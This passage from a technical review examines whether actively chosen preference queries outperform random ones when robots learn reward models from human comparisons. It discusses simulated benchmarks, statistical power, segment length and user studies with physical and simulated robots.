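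Prior training may also have affected the comparison. Because of it, the robots tended to handle objects from the start, so even random pairs were more useful than pairs showing an untrained arm flailing. PEBBLE's exploration phase had a similar effect.

Their paper also argues that active methods are not much more data-efficient than random sampling in practice, citing two studies from outside robot learning, one of them on answering questions about images. Its own comparison is more favourable to active querying. Choosing queries by disagreement helped in some tasks, and the paper reports no task in which it made results worse.

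A simulated teacher answered every query in this test using the true reward, so it could rank two arm movements that differed by a few millimetres. Hejna and Sadigh noticed that pairs chosen by disagreement often looked identical to people. The drawer result therefore shows what active querying can do when the teacher can see every difference.

### Uncertain pairs that no longer matter

Hu and colleagues argued in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the pairs on which a robot's reward model is most uncertain may have little to do with what its current policy is doing, and that pairs from recent behaviour can help it learn better.

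Suppose the mug robot has learned to carry the coffee upright and now passes the person at a distance of 30 to 40 centimetres. Its buffer still contains early movements in which it threw the mug off the table, some to the left and some to the right. The reward models' predictions of which throw was worse may differ widely, since the person never had to compare them. An active rule would select such a pair for the person to compare. The answer would reduce the models' uncertainty, but the robot no longer throws mugs. Asking the person to compare passing distances of 30 and 40 centimetres might provide less information but change the robot's next route.

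The effect of a mistake in the reward model depends on how often the policy meets it. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. The error in the robot's estimate of its average reward is then

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\big(\hat r(s) - r(s)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r$ the true one. If the model is wrong by 5 about thrown mugs, but the robot throws the mug only 0.1% of the time, this contributes 0.005. If it is wrong by 0.2 about the usual distance from the person, where the robot spends 40% of its time, this contributes 0.08, which is 16 times as much.

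Maximum regret and the method of Ellis and colleagues address a related problem by also ignoring differences between reward models that don't affect behaviour. But they need the best behaviour for each candidate reward, or a designer who can say in advance which differences matter. Using recent movements takes much less work. A robot could draw pairs uniformly from its last few episodes without calculating any uncertainty, and its questions would still follow its progress because the answers shape the policy that generates those episodes.

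Choosing at random from the robot's recent movements blurs the line between the strategies, because those movements depend on everything the person has said so far. If a study finds that this works better than looking for disagreement over the whole buffer, that is evidence against seeking uncertainty, but not evidence for drawing questions at random from the robot's entire history. Such a result also doesn't rule out a combination, in which the robot looks for disagreement only among its recent movements.

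Using only recent behaviour to choose queries has two problems. A policy that acts in much the same way each time produces pairs that look alike, which is why Wu and Sun compared the current policy with the previous one. The formula above also describes only the current policy, which training will change. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a high score for holding the mug over the person's lap. The robot has never done this, so no recent pair shows it and the mistake contributes nothing to the sum. Once the robot discovers the high score, it will start holding the mug there. The new behaviour then enters the recent pool, and the person can correct it. In a simulation this only takes some extra training time, but with a physical robot and hot coffee it would be better to ask beforehand.

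### A pool that does not follow the policy

A recent experiment shows that questions don't always have to follow the policy. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained robots for two or more simulated teachers with conflicting preferences. In their version of the half-cheetah task, one teacher preferred fast running and the other a slow gait that used little energy. The program learned a separate reward model for each teacher and trained a set of policies that balanced the teachers' preferences in different ways.

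As in PEBBLE, the robot explored before it asked anything. But according to the paper's description of the algorithm, all the pairs it later showed came from this exploration phase, even though the sessions were spread over training. On the scale where a random policy scores 0 and one trained on the true rewards scores 1, the half-cheetah policies still scored over 0.9 with both teachers. Policies for a one-legged hopping robot reached 81 to 87% of the return from the true rewards in the standard test.

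This looks very different from the failure in Pong, where Christiano and colleagues also kept to early behaviour. The difference may come from how varied the early behaviour was. A half-cheetah that explores will probably run forwards at several speeds before it is trained to, whereas a program that plays Pong at random will rarely win a point. The exploration phase did seem to matter, because when Adikari and colleagues removed it, the half-cheetah learned faster at first but ended with lower returns.

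The number of answers also matters. The half-cheetah normally got 3,900 answers from each teacher, which would take a person over four hours at four seconds each. With so many questions, even a pool full of irrelevant movements will supply some useful pairs. The robots still learned adequate policies from 260 answers per teacher, or about 17 minutes' worth, but they performed better with more answers.

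### Which pair to show, and how much of it

Adikari and colleagues normally drew pairs uniformly, but they also tested an active rule on the half-cheetah. The rule scored ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those with the highest entropy. Its average over five runs was consistently slightly higher than that of uniform sampling. They judged that uniform sampling achieved most of the possible return without the extra computation.

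The teachers in the standard set-up made no mistakes, which favoured the active rule, entropy, but the pool of exploratory movements worked against it. Exploration seeks out unusual states, so the most uncertain pairs may have shown contortions that no teacher would want from a running robot. Hu and colleagues described this mismatch, and the same rule might have gained more from a pool of recent runs.

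Segment length had a larger effect. With 300 answers per teacher, Adikari and colleagues compared segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step. The robots with shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. At that point, the robots with 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters significantly more than which segments the robot shows.

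The comparison holds the number of questions constant but not the amount of video. In 300 questions, each teacher saw 30,000 steps with the longest segments, 21,000 with the middle length and only 600 with single steps, so it is not surprising that the robot learned less from single steps. Few designers would consider segments that short, and the paper reports that the method maintained its performance with shorter segments. The comparison would be more useful if it tested lengths that people might use and kept the total viewing time the same.

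Christiano and colleagues found something similar in 2017. On their simulated robots, single frames did much worse than 1.5-second clips, and the team estimated that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to match the clips' results. Very short clips also save people little time, so a designer who uses them can gain more by lengthening them than by selecting them better.

### Questions that the teacher can answer

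*SPEAR* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the teacher. Because the model can't answer every question the robot might ask, *SPEAR* weights each query's information gain by the probability that the model can answer it. If the weighting is a simple product, a pair worth 0.71 bits that the model has a 0.3 probability of being able to judge scores 0.21. A pair worth 0.4 bits with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.36, so the robot asks about the second pair.

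The rule makes sense, because a teacher can't usefully answer a question without seeing the difference between the two behaviours. But the headline results are weak evidence of how well the rule selects queries. The abstract gives an average success rate of 88.9%, while the results in the paper's table average 88.2%. Both figures are for the whole system, which also gives the robot a warm-up reward. That reward may help the robot behave sensibly earlier and so produce better pairs under any selection rule. Measuring the effect of selection requires comparing two versions that both have the warm-up reward and differ only in how they choose queries.

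### What a better reward model can save

Changing the reward model can greatly reduce the number of answers needed without changing the questions. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) also trained the reward model to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. This training needs no human answers, so it can use all of the robot's experience. The reward model uses the same internal description of the movement to predict preferences. If it has learned that two different leg movements both end in a fall, an answer about one can also teach it something about the other.

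They added this to PEBBLE and tested two versions of the prediction task, with ten runs each. Scores are the robot's reward during training relative to that of a robot trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two were equal.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | With prediction, version 1 | With prediction, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
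| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On the four-legged robot, both versions did better with 50 answers than PEBBLE did with 500. At four seconds per answer, that reduces the time a person spends answering from about 33 minutes to a little over three. The results for robot arms were much weaker. One version failed completely on both arm tasks. With 10,000 answers, the other raised the score for sweeping an object into a target from 0.28 to 0.47, but made practically no difference to the score for pressing a button.

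All these robots chose their queries by disagreement. Metcalf and colleagues wrote that, of the rules in *B-Pref*, this one reliably gave the best policies, but they reported no figures for the others. Their experiment therefore does not show how much the rule still helps once the reward model makes better use of each answer. PreferenceEKF gained little from active querying with a fixed pool, and the gain might be similarly small here. Alternatively, better predictions might make the disagreements more meaningful and so increase the gain.

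### How much could be chance

Results vary a lot from run to run because the teacher's answers and the robot's behaviour affect each other. If the robot happens to make a useful movement early on, the teacher can prefer it, which improves the policy and produces better pairs for the next session. In another run with the same selection rule, the teacher may spend several sessions comparing movements that all end in a fall.

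The results of Metcalf and colleagues give an idea of the size of this variation. PEBBLE's average of 0.56 on the four-legged robot with 500 queries came with a standard deviation of 0.21 across runs. If two selection rules both vary this much and each gets $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$0.21 \times \sqrt{2/n}.$$

A difference has to be about twice this large before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

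| Runs per rule | Comparisons with this many runs | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 0.34 |
| 5 | Christiano and colleagues, robots; Hejna and Sadigh; Adikari and colleagues | 0.27 |
| 10 | Lee and colleagues | 0.19 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the variation depends on the task, the budget and the training method. Still, an experiment with five runs might not show convincingly that active querying helps, even if it raises the score from 0.56 to 0.76. Detecting an improvement of 0.1 would take about 35 runs of each rule.

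A finding of "no difference" from five runs may therefore hide a worthwhile gain or loss. The small lead that Adikari and colleagues found calls for the same caution. The active rule was ahead throughout training, but all points on the learning curve come from the same five runs, so a lucky start can keep a curve ahead until the end. The *B-Pref* comparison is somewhat stronger because it has twice as many runs and two uncertainty-based rules came out ahead.

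Researchers could reduce the problem by running more tests on tasks that need little computation, or by starting both strategies from the same partly trained robot. They could save the policy, the buffer and the reward model halfway through training, run one session of questions with each strategy from the same starting pool, and see which robot improves more. This would measure only the immediate effect of the choice, but repeating it at several stages could show whether active querying helps and, if so, whether it helps more early or late in training.

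### A comparison with language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they collect preferences between pairs of generated answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026) compared active with random selection for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection brought no consistent gain, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The slowdown does not carry over directly to robots, because their reward models are often much smaller. Christiano and colleagues' reward models for simulated robots had two layers of 64 units, so scoring ten candidates per question takes very little computing. The lack of a consistent gain may not carry over to an untrained robot either, because a random pair of its attempts may show two falls. A language model can already write before anyone compares its answers, so a random pair usually contains two readable ones. The result is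 more relevant to robots that start with a capable policy, because their random pairs are more likely to be worth comparing.

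## Studies with people and physical robots

A person who answers a robot's questions may hesitate, give a different answer an hour later, or get bored with clips that look alike. They may also dislike the robot's resulting behaviour, even if the reward model predicts most of their answers. Researchers need studies with people to measure how often these problems occur and whether active querying makes them more likely.

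Most studies with people have compared two active rules or checked whether a single system worked. The table shows five of them. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes one in which a simulated car asked questions while it drove. Only the mini-golf study included a learner that had participants compare pairs drawn uniformly at random.

| Study | Participants | Robot | What the researchers compared | Questions per person | Uniform sampling? |
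|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch querying (2018 and 2024) | 10 | Simulated car and tossing robot | Nothing (one active method) | 150 per task | No |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 in simulators, 12 with the arm | Simulated car and tossing robot, Fetch arm | Volume removal and information gain | 30 | No |
| Mini-golf (2020) | 10 | Fetch arm | Chosen and random queries, two kinds of reward model | 50 | Yes |
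| *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* | 15 | Fetch arm | Demonstrations alone, and one demonstration plus chosen queries | 15 | No |
| Myers and colleagues | 22 | Simulated car | Three rules for when to ask | 8 to 10 per rule, on average | No (random timing only) |

### Chosen and random queries in mini-golf

In the mini-golf study, a Fetch robot controlled the speed and angle of its shots. Each participant gave the eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the target locations, and had to learn from comparisons which shots the participant liked.

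Each person answered 15 questions for each of three learners, plus five random questions reserved for testing, all in shuffled order. Two learners used a Gaussian process, one with queries chosen by information gain and the other with queries drawn uniformly at random. The third also chose queries by information gain but assumed a linear reward. At the end, each learner made the shot it ranked highest, and the person rated it from 1 to 9.

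| Learner | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen queries | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen queries | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen queries did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05). One alternative differed only in using random queries, so this is the most direct evidence that active querying can help when real people answer. The test questions came from the same random source as that alternative's training questions, so they didn't favour the learner with chosen queries.

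The first learner's lead in accuracy is small in absolute terms, however. Ten people each answered five test questions, and the first learner correctly predicted 37 of the 50 answers, while the second predicted 31. The ratings are more direct evidence that people liked the result, but each person rated only one shot per learner.

The linear learner did worst even though it chose its queries, because the best shot under a linear reward always lands near the edge of the robot's range. Switching from a linear reward to a Gaussian process raised the rating by 3.5 points when both learners chose their queries. Switching from random to chosen queries raised it by 1.8 points when both learners used a Gaussian process. As in Zhou and Biyik's simulations, changing the learner made more difference than changing how queries were selected.

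The task was also unusually clear. People had already decided what each target was worth, so they rarely had to weigh one value against another. The result may not hold for the mug, where people might never have thought about how much tilt they would accept in exchange for more clearance.

### Whether informative questions are harder to answer

If a robot asks the questions whose answers it can predict least well, people may also find them hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues tested this in *Asking Easy Questions* for two active rules, volume removal and information gain. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen which question. They had no "about equal" button. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose, from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

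People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. Information gain produced significantly fewer such pairs for driving and tossing, but the paper reports no significant difference for the Fetch arm. In the two simulators, people also preferred the final behaviour learned with information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the arm out of this comparison because planning its best movement would have taken too much computation.

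This supports the worry that volume removal leads to hard questions, but the study may exaggerate the problem. The program scored every pair in its pool, so it could find nearly identical trajectories that a rougher search would have missed.

Nobody in this study rated random questions. The closest evidence comes from the paper's simulations, where the teacher gave slightly fewer wrong answers to information-gain questions than to random ones, and clearly more to volume-removal questions. Information-gain questions are therefore probably about as easy as random ones, at least early in a session.

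The questions may get harder later. At first, plausible reward models can rank pairs differently even when the difference in reward is large. Once the robot has learned roughly what the person wants, the models rank those pairs the same way, and the remaining informative questions are about pairs with closer rewards. In the simulations, information gain reduced wrong answers mainly in the early queries, which fits this explanation. Fifteen questions may be too few for people to notice the change.

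Studies that collect ease ratings also need to measure how much the robot learns. A robot could get excellent ratings by asking questions with obvious answers, such as whether to pour coffee into a mug or onto the floor. Random querying produces some questions like this, and people may enjoy answering them even though the robot learns nothing from the answers.

### Options that look alike and values that conflict

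A person can hesitate between two routes for the mug because they look the same, or because one risks a spill on the laptop and the other a spill on the person.

The two survey questions in *Asking Easy Questions* could help separate choices that are hard because the options look alike from those that are hard because the person's values conflict. If someone can tell the options apart but still finds the choice hard, conflicting values are a more likely cause. The paper reports average ease and the number of indistinguishable pairs separately, so it shows that information gain avoids many pairs that look alike, but not whether it also avoids conflicts.

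The batch experiments show conflicts more clearly. The 2018 and 2024 papers appear to describe the same ten people, who each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing a ball towards two baskets. The robot used volume removal to choose its queries in batches of ten, with varied queries in each batch.

In the tossing task, most people had a favourite basket, but they disagreed about which outcome was second best. Some preferred any basket to a miss. Others preferred a long throw that missed the distant basket to one that landed in the nearer basket, because the long throw was aimed at the right target. A third group was unsure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, and the robot's estimate of their preferences remained much less certain. They had not decided what such a throw was worth, so a better view of the ball would not have helped them.

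People disagreed less about driving, and most of the learned preferences were similar. Sadigh and colleagues had found the same in their 2017 user study with queries chosen one at a time. They used simulation to compare their method with ones that don't choose queries. Of the ten people in the batch experiment, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near misses if the car could keep its speed. The learned weights were less certain for these two people than for the others.

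The researchers judged that 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and 100 for reasonable tossing. No group answered random questions for comparison, so these numbers don't show how many answers active querying saved. The agreement about driving also makes the driving result less impressive, since a car that started with the average driver's preferences might have driven acceptably before anyone answered a question.

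An "about equal" button works well when two behaviours look alike, but it can produce errors when a person's values conflict. If someone presses it because they can't decide between two serious risks, the robot may assign both risks the same reward. A separate "I can't decide" button would let the robot discard the answer or ask about each risk separately.

### When people disagree with the score

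An answer that counts as wrong in a simulation can be reasonable. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated segments after a short practice round. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the segment with the lower true return, because movements with a high return can still look clumsy or indirect.

The interface displayed each segment's true return above the animation to help people with ambiguous pairs, and it discouraged them from answering "equal". This makes labelling smoother but removes some of the hesitation that researchers need to measure when they study query selection. If someone can't see a difference and copies the score, their answer comes from the simulator's reward function. An active rule that tended to choose close pairs would benefit most from this help.

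Instructions to participants can also reduce inconsistency in their answers. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features before answering, to encourage consistent choices, and Myers and colleagues told people to express consistent preferences. This makes methods easier to compare, but people teaching a robot at home may be less consistent.

### Waiting and physical effort

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, people used two systems to train a Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They gave one system five demonstrations by keyboard, and for the other they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal. The researchers picked these numbers so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated user.

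People significantly preferred the system that asked questions to the one that used only demonstrations, and thought that its robot did the task better (p < 0.05). Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, and robots trained only on demonstrations sometimes avoided the block so strongly that they never reached for the goal. Yet people did not rate the system that asked questions as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait, since the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for all 15.

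The study supports adding comparisons to a demonstration, but it had no condition with random questions. Random questions would have avoided the long waits and might have made the system feel easier to use, even if the robot learned more slowly.

Answering also takes longer when people watch a real robot or explore its behaviour. Participants in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) looked for behaviours that a robot could use for four signals. They took an average of 27 seconds per query and 415 seconds in total with a query-based interface. When they could search freely, they took 9 seconds per behaviour but tried about 73, for a total of 654 seconds. The study collected data for learning features and did not compare random with active querying.

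At 27 seconds per answer, 15 answers would take less than seven minutes, while the 700 that Christiano and colleagues collected for a task would take more than five hours. Saving a few queries therefore matters more when people have to watch a robot move than when they can judge short clips in a few seconds.

With an exoskeleton, answering also takes physical effort. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites work by Tucker and colleagues (2020) on tuning an exoskeleton's gait by comparisons. If a wearer walked for a minute with each of the two gaits in a comparison, 15 questions would take half an hour of walking. The wearer might need to rest between questions anyway, so a pause to calculate the next one could be welcome.

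### Deciding when to ask

The robots described so far train on the answers before they perform the task. Myers and colleagues developed a method that lets a robot ask questions while it works, and applied it to a simulated car on a crowded highway. The car can move left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. At any moment it can show the person two of these actions and ask which is better.

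Before the drive, the program learns how to act for many possible sets of preferences, such as different speeds and following distances. During the drive, it keeps a posterior over these sets and updates it after each answer. For each action $a$, it estimates $Q(a)$, the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and drives well afterwards. The value of a question is the expected improvement in the action it will take:

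$$\text{value} = \sum_i P(\text{answer } i)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(a) \mid \text{answer } i\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(a)\big].$$

Suppose the car is behind a slow vehicle and can't move left. It assigns equal probability to two kinds of driver. For an impatient driver, overtaking on the right is worth 10 and slowing down is worth 6. For a cautious driver, overtaking is worth 2 and slowing down is worth 10. Without asking, the car should slow down, because that is worth 8 on average and overtaking is worth 6.

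If the person's answer identifies the right kind of driver 90% of the time, overtaking is worth 9.2 on average after the answer "overtake", and slowing down is worth 9.6 after "slow down". The two answers are equally likely, so asking gives an average of 9.4. The question is therefore worth 1.4, the gain over slowing down without asking. The car asks its most valuable question if the value exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. With a threshold of 1 it would ask this question, and with a threshold of 2 it would just slow down.

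(The formula printed in the paper finds the best action separately for each set of preferences before averaging. By this formula every question would be worth exactly zero, because it assumes that the car already knows which driver it has. The paper's description in words matches the version above.)

If both kinds of driver would want the same action, the question has no value, however much it would reveal about the person. Like maximum regret, this rule therefore ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour. It also accounts only for the current decision and assumes the car won't ask again later in the drive.

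In the study, 22 people used a web interface to supervise five drives with each of three methods, in random order. One alternative method queried the person when the car's estimate of the value of its best action was very uncertain, and the other did so at random moments. Both alternatives offered the two actions with the highest expected value, so even the random one did not sample pairs uniformly. The researchers had set up the methods in simulation to ask similar numbers of questions.

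| Measure | Value of the question | Uncertainty | Random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at important points (1–7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Offered reasonable options (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 |
| Drove the way I wanted (1–7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated at the next step | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

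Participants rated the new method significantly better than random timing on all five survey statements, three of which appear in the table. They rated it significantly better than the uncertainty method only for asking at important points. Its ratings were also better on the other statements, but the sample of 22 people was too small to establish those differences.

The uncertainty method's main fault was repetition, as more than 80% of its questions were identical to the one from the previous step. An answer about one choice may leave the car uncertain for other reasons, and a rule based only on uncertainty will then select the same question again.

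People rated the options as much less reasonable with random timing than with the uncertainty method, although both methods picked the options in the same way. They may have judged the options partly by when the car offered them. An offer to overtake or slow down makes sense behind a slow vehicle but seems strange on an empty road.

Myers and colleagues also ran the method on a Fetch arm that pushed a cup to a goal marked with tape. A simulated expert answered the questions, and the robot started only from positions where the method had already succeeded in simulation. The trial shows that the learned behaviour can work on a real arm. It gives no evidence about learning from people's answers, and neither do the robot trials in *SPEAR*, where a vision-language model answered the questions.

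When a robot asks for preferences during a task, people also have to answer quickly. A driver on a busy road may not have time to compare two options before the car must act. The options can also be hard to understand. "Slow down" is clear, but two small adjustments to seven arm joints are not, so the researchers suggested showing people a simulation of each action.

### Workload in recent studies

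*CRED* (2026) reports a user study of its method for generating queries, which also designs the situations in which the robot's trajectories take place. The study compares this method with two others, labelled DR-RR and MBP in the paper. People answered six questions per task about tabletop and navigation behaviour. They found CRED's questions easier to evaluate, and the median workload on NASA-TLX was 1.83 for CRED, 2.67 for DR-RR and 2.33 for MBP. These differences between methods were no larger than the usual differences between people, since the interquartile ranges, which cover the middle half of the scores, were between 1.00 and 1.92 points wide.

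This is further evidence that a more sophisticated way to generate queries need not tire people, although people have little time to get tired in six questions. It doesn't establish an advantage over uniform sampling from a fixed pool. The researchers later ran the learned rewards on physical robots, but these runs were demonstrations for a video.

Fatigue limits what researchers can test in longer sessions. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on assistive robots for people with paralysis, compares three ways of collecting preferences: a questionnaire, spoken or written feedback, and pairwise comparisons covering all 153 possible pairs of settings. The researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, so participants had to average less than 12 seconds per comparison to finish all the pairs. At 27 seconds each, the full set would take 69 minutes.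 Since the pairwise method includes every pair, choosing the order actively would help only people who stopped early.

People may also find questions tiring because they don't know what the questions are meant to teach the robot. One participant who trained the Fetch arm said it was tricky to work out what the questions were about, and wanted the robot to point out differences such as which movement avoided a collision better. Merker and colleagues tested this idea in a user study with ten queries for each of two tasks. In some conditions, an explanation before the queries named the feature that the robot needed to learn more about, such as distance from the laptop. The study varied the explanations separately from the robot's initial beliefs about the reward, so it could distinguish the benefit of clearer questions from that of better-informed ones. Neither factor compared the queries with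 uniformly sampled ones.

### What such small samples can support

A study with ten people can detect large effects but may easily miss moderate ones. Suppose each participant rates two methods for ease, and the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across participants. A study with ten people would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of about 1.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. With 15 people, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 points, and with 22 people, about 0.9. The lack of a significant difference in ease among the 15 people who trained the Fetch arm therefore doesn't show that the two systems were equally easy.

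The participants may not represent the people who will use the robots either. Those in the mini-golf study were between 19 and 28 years old, and six of the 15 who compared demonstrations with questions had experience in robotics. Using simulators or recorded videos instead of physical robots may be less of a problem. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* cites research in which people gave similar ratings to recorded and physical robots when the task was simple. But a video can't reproduce the effort of walking in an exoskeleton or the discomfort of hot coffee passing close by.

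Researchers also can't look up a person's true reward function. They can give everyone the same goal, as in *CRED*, and compare the learned reward with it. This makes errors measurable, but it tests how well people apply an instruction, and someone who follows it perfectly may still not like the robot's behaviour. If people express their own preferences, researchers must rely on test answers and ratings, which contain the same inconsistencies as the training answers.

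None of the studies in the table measured how many random questions it takes to match a given number of actively chosen ones. The mini-golf study came closest, but it compared the two strategies only after 15 questions each. A stronger test would use the same learner for both strategies, record accuracy after every few answers, and include waiting time and ease ratings. If people's rating differences varied as much as in the example above, it would need about 34 participants to detect a difference of 0.75 points in ease.
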